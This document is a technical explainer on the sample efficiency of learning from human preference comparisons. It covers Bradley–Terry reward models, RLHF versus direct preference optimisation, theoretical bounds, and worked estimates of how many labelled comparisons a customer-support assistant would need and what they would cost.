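# Statistical efficiency of preference learning from human comparisons

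## What is learned from comparisons, and how efficiency is measured

Preference learning fits a statistical model to choices between options. People who cannot rate a text's quality reliably can usually say which of two texts they prefer. A statistician can then estimate a score for each text from enough of these choices. Psychologists used the method in the 1920s, and it later spread to ranking and recommendation systems. Developers of language models now use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant whose answers people like.

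The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then ask people to choose between two of its answers at a time, and fit a reward model to the choices. The reward model is a function that gives each prompt and answer a score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well. A comparison is one label recording which of two answers to the same prompt a person prefers, and n is the number of comparisons. Each comparison costs money and carries little information, so a method's statistical efficiency is usually measured by how many it needs before the tuned model comes close to the best one attainable.

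### One comparison

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model from Google, answered Jacob Zuma. OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

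A developer learns from this label that one person preferred the second answer to the first on one occasion. The label doesn't show how strong the preference was, or whether the reason was the name, the caution or the length. Another annotator might have chosen the short answer. It also doesn't show whether either answer was good, since two excellent answers and two poor ones can produce the same label.

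More labels remove some of this uncertainty. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that pairwise comparison data encode, for each prompt and pair of answers, the probability that the first answer wins. A developer could estimate that probability directly by asking many people to compare the same pair. But a language model can produce too many different answers for people to compare every pair, so the developer needs an assumption that lets labels on some pairs inform the estimates for others.

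### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and only the difference between two rewards affects the choice:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

σ is the logistic function. Two options with equal rewards are each preferred 50% of the time. The option with the higher reward is preferred 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 95% when they differ by 3.

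This assumption is stronger than it looks. It implies that if answer A beats B 73% of the time, and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time. Pukdee and colleagues state the general condition that the odds of one answer over another must equal a ratio of two positive numbers, one for each answer. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 60 to 40, the three odds are 1.5 each and multiply to about 3.4. Ratios of that kind always multiply to 1 around such a cycle, so no set of rewards fits these preferences. Fitting still returns a model, which with enough data is the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real preference probabilities, averaged over the pairs that annotators saw. Two companies that ask the same people about different pairs can therefore end up with different reward models.

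Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so they cannot be used to recover its absolute level. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the training objective described below, even if the amount differs between prompts. The missing level therefore does no harm to tuning, but it matters to someone deciding whether to release the model, because comparisons alone cannot establish that the answers to billing questions are better than those to password questions, or that either are acceptable.

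The unit of reward, unlike the zero point, has a fixed meaning. As a running example, suppose a company tunes a customer-support assistant and assumes that all true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Two answers then differ by at most 1, so even the best possible answer beats the worst only 73% of the time. Real support desks surely produce pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, but the narrow range is a common simplification in the theory and makes the arithmetic easier.

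To fit the reward model, developers choose its parameters so as to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a comparison in which the annotator preferred y_w to y_l, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

A reward model's loss on a comparison is 0.31 if it scores the winner 1 higher than the loser, 0.69 if it scores the two equally, and 1.31 if it scores the loser 1 higher. Liu and colleagues point out that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, minimizing this loss is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features.

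### From rewards to a policy

A policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference tuning. Developers rarely let the tuned policy π chase the learned reward without restraint, because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those that people compared. They therefore maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

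The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from π, of log(π / π_ref). It measures how far the tuned policy π has moved from π_ref, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). The regularisation strength β is the penalty per nat. Many theoretical papers write η = 1/β, so a large η means weak regularisation.

The problem has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the objective is the average under π of r − β log(π / π_ref). Writing r as β log exp(r/β) and collecting the logarithms turns this into −β times the average of log(π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))). The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, but it becomes one after division by its sum over all answers, Z(x). With π_opt as the name for that distribution, the objective reads

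β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt).

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each answer's probability reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. An answer that the reference policy never gives stays at probability zero, however high its reward.

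The company in the example sets β = 0.1. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, with rewards 0.6 and 0.5. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better answer by e, to about 73:27. Annotators comparing the same two answers would pick the better one only 52.5% of the time. At this β, the policy's log-odds are ten times as sensitive to reward differences as the annotators' are, and equally sensitive to errors in the learned reward.

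### Fitting the policy directly

Two-stage RLHF fits a reward model and then optimises the policy against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, goes from comparisons to policy in one step. Taking logarithms of the optimum and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is hard to compute, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only their difference, so it cancels. Putting the expression into the loss for the reward model, with the policy π under training in place of π_opt, yields the DPO loss:

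−log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ).

DPO still uses maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model, but the policy's log-ratios take the place of the reward, which is why Lambert insists that DPO learns a reward model at its core. At β = 0.1, the policy must shift the log-odds between two answers by 10 nats relative to the reference to express a reward difference of 1.

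### The size of the two models

The number of samples needed grows with the number of parameters to estimate, and the two methods estimate different parameters. The company's reward model is linear, so the reward is a weighted sum of d_R = 50 features of the prompt and answer. Its policy is log-linear, so the probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of d_P = 500 features. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two methods for these same classes of reward model and policy, also with rewards between 0 and 1.

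They also prove that the reward and policy classes can be compatible. The logarithm of the optimal policy is log π_ref plus r/β, minus a term that depends only on the prompt. If the reference policy is log-linear and the 50 reward features are weighted sums of the 500 policy features, then the optimal policy is also log-linear. The example assumes both conditions, which rules out misspecification, the case where the chosen class does not contain the true reward or the optimal policy.

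Fifty features is small compared with the 4,096 that Liu and colleagues list for the internal representation of LLaMA 7B, a modest open model from Meta, and the 12,288 they list for GPT-3. Developers also normally train the whole network along with the final weights. The example shows how the quantities change together. Each comparison costs the company $0.67, which *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates from a commercial annotation price list, so a thousand comparisons cost $670.

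### The gap and the number of comparisons

The suboptimality gap, ε, is the average true reward of the best policy minus that of the learned policy, over the prompts that users send. The regularised gap is the same difference after the divergence penalty is subtracted from each policy's reward, so the best policy is π_opt. From the rewritten objective above, the regularised gap of any policy π equals β · KL(π ‖ π_opt), averaged over prompts.

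The plain gap and the regularised gap can differ for the same policy. With the two answers whose rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, the regularised optimum at β = 0.1 earns an average reward of 0.573. Its regularised gap is zero by definition, but its plain gap is 0.027, because a policy that always gave the better answer would earn 0.6. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the plain gap, while Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, bound the regularised one. Comparing these bounds without first converting them to the same measure is a mistake that affects the choice of β in practice.

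Sample complexity is the number of comparisons sufficient or necessary to reach a gap of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The δ allows for an unlucky draw of prompts and labels. Making δ smaller requires few extra comparisons. The bound of Zhu and colleagues depends on δ and the number of parameters d through the term d + log(1/δ), so with 50 parameters, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises the number of comparisons by about 7%.

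Most of the data needed goes toward lowering ε. At the slow rate, the gap shrinks like √(d/n), so the number of comparisons needed grows as d/ε² and halving the gap takes four times the data. At the fast rate, the gap shrinks like d/n, so the number needed grows as d/ε and halving the gap takes twice the data.

### Covering number and coverage

A neural network's parameter count can't serve as d in these formulas, because many of the parameters are redundant. Theorists instead replace d with the logarithm of the covering number. Zhao and colleagues define the covering number as the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within a set distance of one of them, at every prompt and answer. For a linear model, d and this logarithm are similar in size. If ten values of each parameter give a fine enough grid, 50 parameters need 10⁵⁰ functions, and the natural logarithm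 of that number is about 115, or 2.3 per parameter.

The coverage coefficient C, despite the similar name, concerns the data. It is the largest ratio, over all prompts and answers, of the target policy's probability of giving an answer to the probability under the policy that produced the compared answers. If the target policy gives a certain answer to a prompt 20% of the time and the data-producing policy gave it 1% of the time, C is at least 20, and a thousand comparisons on that prompt, with two answers each, contain the answer only about 20 times. When the reference policy produces the data and the optimum is the target, C in the running example cannot exceed e¹⁰, about 22,000, because rewards span at most 1 and β is 0.1, but this bound is too high to be of much use.

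Zhao and colleagues also define coverage through reward functions instead of probabilities. Their measure is the largest possible ratio of two candidate rewards' squared disagreement on a single answer to their average squared disagreement on the reference policy's answers. For a linear reward, a well-chosen data policy keeps this ratio proportional to the number of parameters, even where some probability ratios are enormous. Nika and colleagues call their measure of coverage a "covering number".

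### Bounds up to constants

An upper bound on sample complexity guarantees that a particular method reaches the gap on every problem in a stated class with a given number of comparisons. A lower bound shows that every method needs at least a given number of comparisons on some problem in the class. When the two bounds depend on ε, d and the other quantities in the same way, theorists say that they match up to constants, and no method can improve the worst case by more than a constant factor. The company's problem may still be easier than the worst case.

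The constants in these bounds can be large. The upper bound of Zhu and colleagues on the number of comparisons contains an unspecified constant and a factor of 1/γ², where γ is the slope of the logistic function at the far end of the range of rewards. Where the curve is flat, a change in reward hardly alters the labels, so they carry little information. The factor is about 26 for a range of 1 and about 22,600 for a range of 5. The upper bound of Zhao and colleagues has a factor that grows as e^B, where B is the largest reward, and they acknowledge that it can be exponentially large. Their lower bound has no such factor, so the two bounds match only while rewards stay small.

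A planner can rely more on how such a bound scales than on the absolute number it gives. If the number of comparisons needed grows as d_R/ε², a reward model with twice the parameters needs about twice the data whatever the constant is, provided that the method and the source of the answers stay the same. But if a formula with every constant set to one gives 1,000 comparisons, or $670, restoring the factor of 26 alone raises that to 26,000 comparisons and more than $17,000, while a benign problem might need fewer than 1,000. These bounds also don't settle which of two methods is cheaper at a given budget when one has the fast rate and the other the slow rate. The fast one is cheaper once ε is small enough, but how small depends on the constants, which the company has to measure on its own data.

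## Estimating how many comparisons a reward model needs

The number of comparisons needed to train a reward model depends on how much each label narrows down the reward. Statisticians measure this by Fisher information, the expected curvature of the log-likelihood at the true value of a parameter. When the log-likelihood curves sharply, it falls quickly on both sides of its peak, so few other values remain plausible.

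### The information in one comparison

Let z be the true difference in reward between two answers, so that the first wins with probability p = σ(z). The log-likelihood of a label is log p if the first answer wins and log(1 − p) if it loses. The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), so the derivative with respect to z is 1 − p after a win and −p after a loss. The second derivative is −p(1 − p) in both cases. One comparison therefore carries information

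p(1 − p).

If p is the probability that the better answer wins, p(1 − p) is 0.25 for evenly matched answers, 0.20 at a reward difference of 1, and about 0.045 at a difference of 3. With m labels on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 1/√(m · p(1 − p)). Reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 labels if the answers are evenly matched and about 2,200 if their rewards differ by 3. At $0.67 a label, that costs $268 and roughly $1,480, respectively. Lopsided pairs need more labels because almost every label favors the same answer. At a difference of 5, the weaker answer wins about once in 150 comparisons, and a developer can distinguish a difference of 5 from one of 6 only by how often those rare wins occur.

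A reward model has to estimate the weights on its features, though, and not the difference for one pair. Write θ for the list of weights and v for the features of the first answer minus those of the second, so that z = θ · v. By the chain rule, the information about the weights is the matrix

p(1 − p) · v vᵀ.

One comparison thus gives information about only one combination of weights, the one along v. Comparing two answers that differ only in length gives no information about the weight on politeness. If the answers have identical features, the comparison gives no information about any weight, even though they are evenly matched and p(1 − p) is at its maximum. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) points out that comparisons need variety in the features as well as nontrivial outcomes.

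These two needs conflict because answers with very different features tend to have very different rewards. With a single feature of weight 1, the information is z² · p(1 − p). It rises from 0.20 at a difference of 1 to a peak of 0.44 near 2.4, then falls to 0.17 at 5. At the peak, the better answer wins 92% of the time. In the running example, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so p(1 − p) never drops below 0.197, and nearly all the variation in information comes from the feature differences.

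### Linear rewards

The sum of these matrices over all n comparisons is the total information, and for large n its inverse approximates the covariance of the errors in the estimated weights. Zhu and colleagues prove a guarantee for finite n, assuming that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the features and weights have bounded length. For a language model, the features usually come from the pretrained network with its last layer removed, and only a new last layer is trained on the comparisons.

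Their measure of error covers only the directions in which the compared answers differ. Let Δ be the estimated weights minus the true ones, and let Σ be the average of v vᵀ over the n pairs. Then

ΔᵀΣΔ = average of (Δ · v)² over the compared pairs,

and the error is the square root of this, the typical mistake in a predicted reward difference. If no pair in the data differs in politeness, the weight on politeness can be completely wrong while the error stays small.

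The bound comes from setting the noise in the labels against the curvature of the loss. At the true weights, the gradient of the average loss is the average of (p − y)v, where y is 1 if the first answer won and 0 if it lost. Its expected value is zero, and each label has a variance of at most 1/4. After a rescaling of the features that turns Σ into the identity matrix, the d_R directions together give the gradient a typical length of at most ½√(d_R/n). The curvature in each direction is at least γ, the smallest value of p(1 − p) over the range of rewards. The minimum of a loss with that much curvature lies no farther from the true weights than 2/γ times the length of the gradient there. So, up to a constant and a small allowance for δ,

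error ≤ (1/γ) · √(d_R/n).

Since γ shrinks roughly as e^(−R) for a range of rewards R, the number of comparisons grows as e^(2R). Once the range is large, each further unit multiplies the number by about seven. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) calls this a serious weakness for language models, where one answer often beats another almost every time, so the range must be large. It proposes choosing the comparisons adaptively, which a later section covers. Part of the e^(2R) factor arises only because the proof treats every pair as if it were the most lopsided one. Large-sample theory uses the actual p(1 − p) of each pair. For a range of 1, this multiplies the number of comparisons by between 4 and 5.1, instead of the 26 in the bound of Zhu and colleagues.

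The estimate may not be finite. If some combination of features favours the winner in every comparison, increasing its weight always improves the fit, so maximum likelihood pushes the weight to infinity. Zhu and colleagues prevent this by capping the length of the weights. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility*, object that the size of the estimate in such a direction then depends much more on the cap or penalty than on the labels. For any fixed list of pairs, they derive a number of labels above which a finite estimate exists with high probability without a cap. They also show that the information matrix governs the best achievable error at finite n, as in the classical theory. A poorly covered direction still increases the error, but past some baseline requirements, the number of labels at which maximum likelihood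 becomes nearly optimal depends on the effective rank of the inverse information matrix (usually the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest), not on the worst direction alone.

### From reward error to a budget

A reward error affects the company only by changing which answers the policy chooses. Zhu and colleagues bound the suboptimality gap by the reward error times a factor Λ, which grows as the features of the best policy's answers move away from the directions the comparisons cover. The bound holds for a policy chosen after lowering the estimated reward of poorly covered answers, since a policy that maximizes the unadjusted estimate can fail however many labels are collected. They also prove that on some problems no method can guarantee a gap smaller than a constant times Λ√(d_R/n).

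If Λ and every constant equal one, the gap is √(d_R/n), so the company needs n = d_R/ε² comparisons to reach a gap of ε. For d_R = 50 parameters and a gap of 0.05, it needs 50/0.05² = 20,000 comparisons.

| Parameters | Gap | Comparisons | Cost at $0.67 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 20,000 | $13,400 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 40,000 | $26,800 |
| 50 | 0.025 | 80,000 | $53,600 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 160,000 | $107,200 |

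Before paying the extra $40,200 in the third row for the smaller gap, the company should consider that individual users could hardly detect the improvement. An answer whose reward is 0.05 higher wins 51.2% of comparisons, and one whose reward is 0.025 higher wins 50.6%.

Setting Λ to one is optimistic. If answers can vary in all 50 features independently and the best answer gets all of them right, the errors in the 50 weights add up and Λ is about √50. The requirement then becomes d_R²/ε², which is a million comparisons and would cost $670,000.

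An experiment by Pukdee and colleagues suggests how much the choice of pairs matters on real data. They trained four versions of a linear reward model, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset, using frozen features from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four on general instructions from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, using labels from another reward model. The version trained on HH-RLHF, where many comparisons concern safety, ranked 74.0% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 82.2% for the version trained on UltraFeedback. Both versions had the same number of comparisons and parameters, so a budget based only on those two numbers would not have accounted for the difference.

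### Rankings of several answers

Annotators can also rank K answers to a prompt at once. The usual assumption is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator first picks one of the K answers as the best, choosing each with probability proportional to e^r, then picks the best of those that remain in the same way, and so on. With K = 2, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

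Zhu and colleagues compare two ways to fit a reward model to rankings of K responses. One maximises the likelihood of the whole ranking. The other splits it into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treats each as a comparison, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Both errors shrink as √(d_R/n), where n now counts rankings. Going by the bounds, the whole-ranking method would need K⁴ times as many rankings, or 256 times as many at K = 4. Zhu and colleagues attribute this extra factor to a loose proof, and show that the whole-ranking method is more efficient for large n.

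When the K answers are equally good, a whole ranking carries as much information as 2(K − H_K) separate comparisons among the same answers, where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. Splitting the ranking into pairs extracts the equivalent of 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)) comparisons.

| Answers ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth in comparisons, whole ranking | Worth in comparisons, split into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
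| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 7.9 |

Splitting a ranking of four answers therefore loses only about 6% of the information. Counting its six pairs as six independent comparisons is a worse mistake. A company that needs 20,000 comparisons and buys 3,333 rankings on that basis gets the equivalent of about 12,000. A ranking of four is good value if it costs less than about 3.6 comparisons, or $2.41 here. The model also assumes that annotators rank long lists as carefully as short ones. Zhu and colleagues consider only small K for this reason, and cite advice to ask about no more than seven options.

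### Rewards that are not linear

For a general class of reward functions, the logarithm of the covering number takes the place of d_R. To see why, suppose first that the class contains only N functions, one of them the true reward. Take a wrong function whose mean squared error on the compared pairs is e². The probability that it fits n labels at least as well as the true reward falls roughly as exp(−n · e²), leaving out constants. The probability that any of the functions with an error that large fits so well is at most N times this, which drops below δ once

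n ≥ log(N/δ) / e².

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves a bound of this form for rewards between 0 and 1. The printed constant is 2e, about 5.4, but the proof uses a lower limit of 1/(2e) on the slope of the logistic function. The inverse square of that limit gives a constant of 4e², about 30, which is close to the 26 for linear rewards.

Most useful classes of reward functions are infinite, so *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the number of functions with the covering number. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the similar bracketing number, which counts the pairs of upper and lower limits needed to enclose the preference probabilities of every reward function. For linear rewards, the logarithm of the bracketing number is at most of order d · log(BR/ε), where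 B and R limit the lengths of the weights and features and ε is the tolerance. With 50 parameters, BR = 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, this expression is about 150. The general argument would then require 60,000 comparisons, while the linear one requires 20,000.

These arguments still assume that the class contains the true reward, and they bound the error in predictions, not parameters. Bounds on the parameters of a non-linear model are harder to obtain. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that extending Zhu and colleagues' result to non-linear rewards leaves an error that remains even with unlimited data. Their own bound goes to zero if the reward is smooth in its parameters and the comparisons cover every direction in which those parameters can change it. A model with more parameters than comparisons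 can't meet the coverage condition, because each comparison covers only one direction. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for a reward model with billions of parameters and 20,000 labels.

### Neural networks and intrinsic dimension

Theorists have tried to base their bounds on properties of the reward being learned instead of the neural network's parameter count. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the reward has smoothness s, roughly the number of times one can differentiate it. Apart from a dimension-dependent constant, the main term in the bound shrinks as n^(−s/(D + 2s)), where n is the number of comparisons and D is the number of inputs. The bound is of no practical use if the inputs are the 4,096 numbers in a modest language model's internal representation, because with s = 2, doubling the data would lower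 it by about 0.03%.

*Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2023) obtains a better rate by assuming that the inputs lie on a low-dimensional curved surface and that the reward depends on them only through k smooth features, which the network must learn. A larger network approximates such a reward more closely but has a larger covering number. With the network size that best balances these two effects, the error shrinks as n^(−s/(2s + 2k)), up to logarithmic factors, and the number of inputs no longer appears in the exponent.

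Reaching a reward error of 0.05 then takes about 20^(2 + 2k/s) labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. For s = 4, this is 8,000 labels if k = 2, 160,000 if k = 4, and 64 million if k = 8. Li and colleagues use this result to explain why small sets of human labels are enough to tune large models. The explanation works only if k is small relative to s, and the theorem takes both as given. Their labels also carry slightly more information than ordinary comparisons, because the annotator chooses among two options and a fixed third one whose reward is known to be zero. Including the third option determines the absolute level of the reward, which pairwise comparisons cannot do.

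A rough estimate of the reward can be enough when one answer is clearly best. Luo and colleagues measure how clear the best answer is with a number a between 0 and 1, which is higher when fewer prompts have a close second-best answer. They bound the gap by the mean squared reward error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2a). If that squared error is 0.0025, the bound is 0.14 at a = 0, 0.05 at a = 0.5, and close to 0.0025 as a approaches 1, again with constants set to one. Assuming few near-ties suits a short list of distinct options better than free text, where a slightly reworded copy of the best answer is almost as good, so every prompt has a near-tie.

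In practice, a network's error may fall more slowly than √(1/n). Pukdee and colleagues trained a two-layer network on synthetic comparisons whose true scores came from another network of the same design. Increasing the number of comparisons sixteenfold, from 2,048 to 32,768, reduced the error from 0.191 to 0.102. The √(1/n) rate would have reduced it to 0.048. Their bound for general classes typically implies that the error shrinks only as n^(−1/4), which would give 0.095. If the company's network behaved like this one, halving the error would take about sixteen times the data instead of four.

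### Labels and the environment

So far each prompt has received one answer. An assistant that looks up orders and asks follow-up questions acts over several steps, and what happens after each step depends on its environment, which includes customers and databases. A trajectory is the record of one such interaction from start to finish. To find a good policy, a developer has to learn both how the environment responds and which trajectories people prefer, but only the preferences require human labels.

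Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed an algorithm around this separation. It first explores the environment without any labels and learns how it responds. Next it generates pairs of trajectories that differ in feature directions not yet covered. Annotators then label all the pairs in one batch, and the algorithm fits a linear reward and computes a policy. For an environment with S states and A possible actions, leaving out factors for the length of the episode and the range of rewards, it needs about

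d_R²/ε² labels and (S²·A·d_R + d_R²)/ε² pairs of trajectories.

With 50 parameters, 100 states, 10 actions and a gap of 0.05, this comes to a million labels and two billion pairs of trajectories. An earlier algorithm asked for a label on every pair it collected, so it would have needed two billion labels too. The algorithm must guard against errors in all the weights adding up, which explains both the square on d_R and the million comparisons above.

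Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, reach a similar separation for more general rewards. Their method places an interface between people and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and the interface keeps the set of all reward functions that fit the labels so far. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory, the interface checks whether the functions in the set roughly agree on it. If they do, it returns that value without collecting new labels. Otherwise it asks people to compare the trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory several times, and discards the functions that no longer fit. The algorithm needs no more interaction with the environment than it would with known rewards. The number of labels grows with the square of the reward class's eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of trajectories in which each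 reward can't be predicted from the earlier ones. For linear rewards, the eluder dimension is about d_R.

The separation has limits. The number of labels also depends on how accurate the rewards must be for the learning algorithm to work, and some algorithms need more accuracy in more complex environments. For one algorithm that Wang and colleagues analyse, the number of labels therefore depends on a measure of the environment's complexity. The separation also helps only if the reward is simpler than the environment. If every combination of state and action has its own unrelated reward, then d_R is S·A, and the number of labels grows as (S·A)² while the number of episodes grows only as S·A.

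Long episodes can require many more labels, because the number needed grows exponentially with the range of a trajectory's total reward, which can grow with the trajectory's length. Zhan and colleagues show that asking people to compare single actions avoids much of this increase. The exponent then depends on how much reward one wrong action can lose if the policy acts optimally afterwards, which is often far less than the total. But annotators must judge each action by its eventual consequences, which is harder than judging a finished conversation.

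## Choosing between a separate reward model and fitting the policy directly

In the running example, the developer uses 20,000 comparisons to fit the 50 weights of a reward model. DPO uses the same kind of labels to fit the 500 weights of the policy, so one might guess that it needs ten times as many comparisons. Nika and colleagues prove bounds that imply this ratio, but only if the developer tunes β for DPO.

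### The two bounds

Nika and colleagues assume that the true reward is linear, that the regularised optimum is log-linear, and that the developer solves every optimisation problem exactly, so that only the limited number of labels causes errors. They bound the plain gap, not the regularised one. With constants and coverage factors set to one, the bounds are

βM + √(d_R/n) for two-stage RLHF, and

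βM + d_P/(βn) for DPO.

M is the KL divergence between a policy that always gives the best answer and the reference policy. If the reference policy gives the best answer with probability q, M is log(1/q).

Aiming for the regularised optimum instead of the best policy causes a loss that more labels cannot reduce. The term βM is an upper bound on this loss. In the earlier example with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, the loss was 0.027 and the bound is 0.069. The loss can be much larger when the reference policy rarely gives the best answer. Suppose the reference policy gives the best answer 1% of the time, and the only alternative has a reward 0.36 lower. Then M is 4.6, the bound is 0.46, and the regularised optimum loses 0.26, about five times the gap of 0.05 that the company wants.

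The term √(d_R/n) is the reward model's error, as in the previous section. It does not contain β, so a developer using two-stage RLHF can in principle remove the bias by setting β to zero.

The DPO term, d_P/(βn), comes from DPO's logistic regression, which predicts each label from β times the policy's weights. A label therefore carries only β² times as much information about those weights as it would about the weights of a reward, so the squared error in the log-probabilities is about d_P/(β²n). For small errors, the KL divergence is proportional to this squared error. The regularised gap is β times the divergence, so it scales as d_P/(βn).

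Lowering β therefore reduces DPO's bias but increases its estimation error. With 200,000 comparisons and M = 1, the bound changes as follows:

| β | Bias | Estimation error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.213 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.125 |

The sum is smallest at β = √(d_P/(Mn)), where it equals 2√(M · d_P/n). Setting M = 1 and dropping the factor of two, like the other constants, gives DPO a bound of √(d_P/n), which differs from the bound for two-stage RLHF only in having d_P in place of d_R. For a gap of 0.05, DPO needs 500/0.05² = 200,000 comparisons, which cost $134,000, while two-stage RLHF needs 20,000, which cost $13,400. Keeping the factor of two would raise DPO's requirement to 800,000. If the figures without that factor are right, two-stage RLHF is cheaper for the company as long as the extra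 computing and engineering for reinforcement learning cost less than $120,600.

The full bounds also multiply the estimation terms by coverage factors, one for the reward features and one for the policy features. Each factor is 1 over the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of the average v vᵀ, so a single direction in which the compared answers barely differ makes the factor large. Nika and colleagues limit the feature vectors to length 1, so each factor is at least √d/2, apart from a small stabilising term. With perfectly even coverage, the factors are still 3.5 for 50 reward features and 11 for 500 policy features. Including them raises the two requirements to 250,000 and 2.2 million comparisons, but lowers the ratio between them only from 10 to about 9.

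### Where the bounds mislead

If β stays fixed, the bounds cross. At β = 0.1, the reward-model bound √(50/n) equals the DPO bound 500/(0.1n) at 500,000 comparisons, and beyond that DPO has the smaller bound. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO seems to do better for large n. But the crossing is probably an effect of the proof. The argument that gives d_P/(βn) for DPO also applies to a policy derived from a reward model, where it gives d_R/(βn), which here is a tenth of DPO's term at every n. Zhao and colleagues prove a fast rate of this kind for the regularised gap of two-stage learning, which the next section discusses.

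The bounds in Nika and colleagues' paper don't support their remark that two-stage RLHF has the smaller gap when there are fewer comparisons than parameters, as is usual for large language models. When n is below d_R, √(d_R/n) exceeds 1, and no gap can exceed 1 when all rewards lie between 0 and 1. DPO's bound holds only once n passes a threshold, which grows at least as fast as d_P² if the comparisons cover every policy feature.

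Dropping the assumption of exact optimisation barely changes the number of comparisons needed. Gradient descent adds an error whose bound shrinks by a factor of e every n steps for the reward model and every n/β steps for DPO. In the example, that is 20,000 steps for the reward model and four million for DPO. The extra steps take computing time but require no more comparisons.

### When a reward is simpler than its policy

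Since the 50 reward features are combinations of the 500 policy features, the company could in theory give its policy 50 adjustable weights and run DPO on those. The policy would be proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), with the reward weights as its only parameters, and its DPO loss would be identical to the reward model's loss. But sampling from such a policy takes a lot of computation, because the formula applies to whole answers and a language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Choosing a token well requires predicting how good the finished answer will be.

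Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, write the optimal policy in this token-by-token form. The probability of each token depends on the average of exp(r/β) over everything the reference policy might write after it. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and its reward is 1 if the second token is right and 0 otherwise. The reference policy gets the second token right 50% of the time when the first token is A, and 10% of the time when it is B. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by five, although the reward doesn't depend on the first token. A reward model needs one weight for this task. The policy also has to encode how likely the reference policy is to get the second token right after each first token, which can be a very complicated function when there are thousands of possible first tokens.

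A separate reward model has less of an advantage when the policy doesn't need to plan far ahead. If the assistant only picks one of twenty prewritten replies, each answer is a single choice, and the policy can use the same features as the reward. In the latest version of *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, a linear model of one-step choices shows no gap between the two methods. Planning also matters little if each token earns its own reward regardless of the others. For example, a company that wants its assistant to stop using a certain word can lower that word's probability everywhere. A separate reward model also helps less when the reward itself is hard to learn. Judging whether a technical diagnosis is correct may take as much knowledge as making it.

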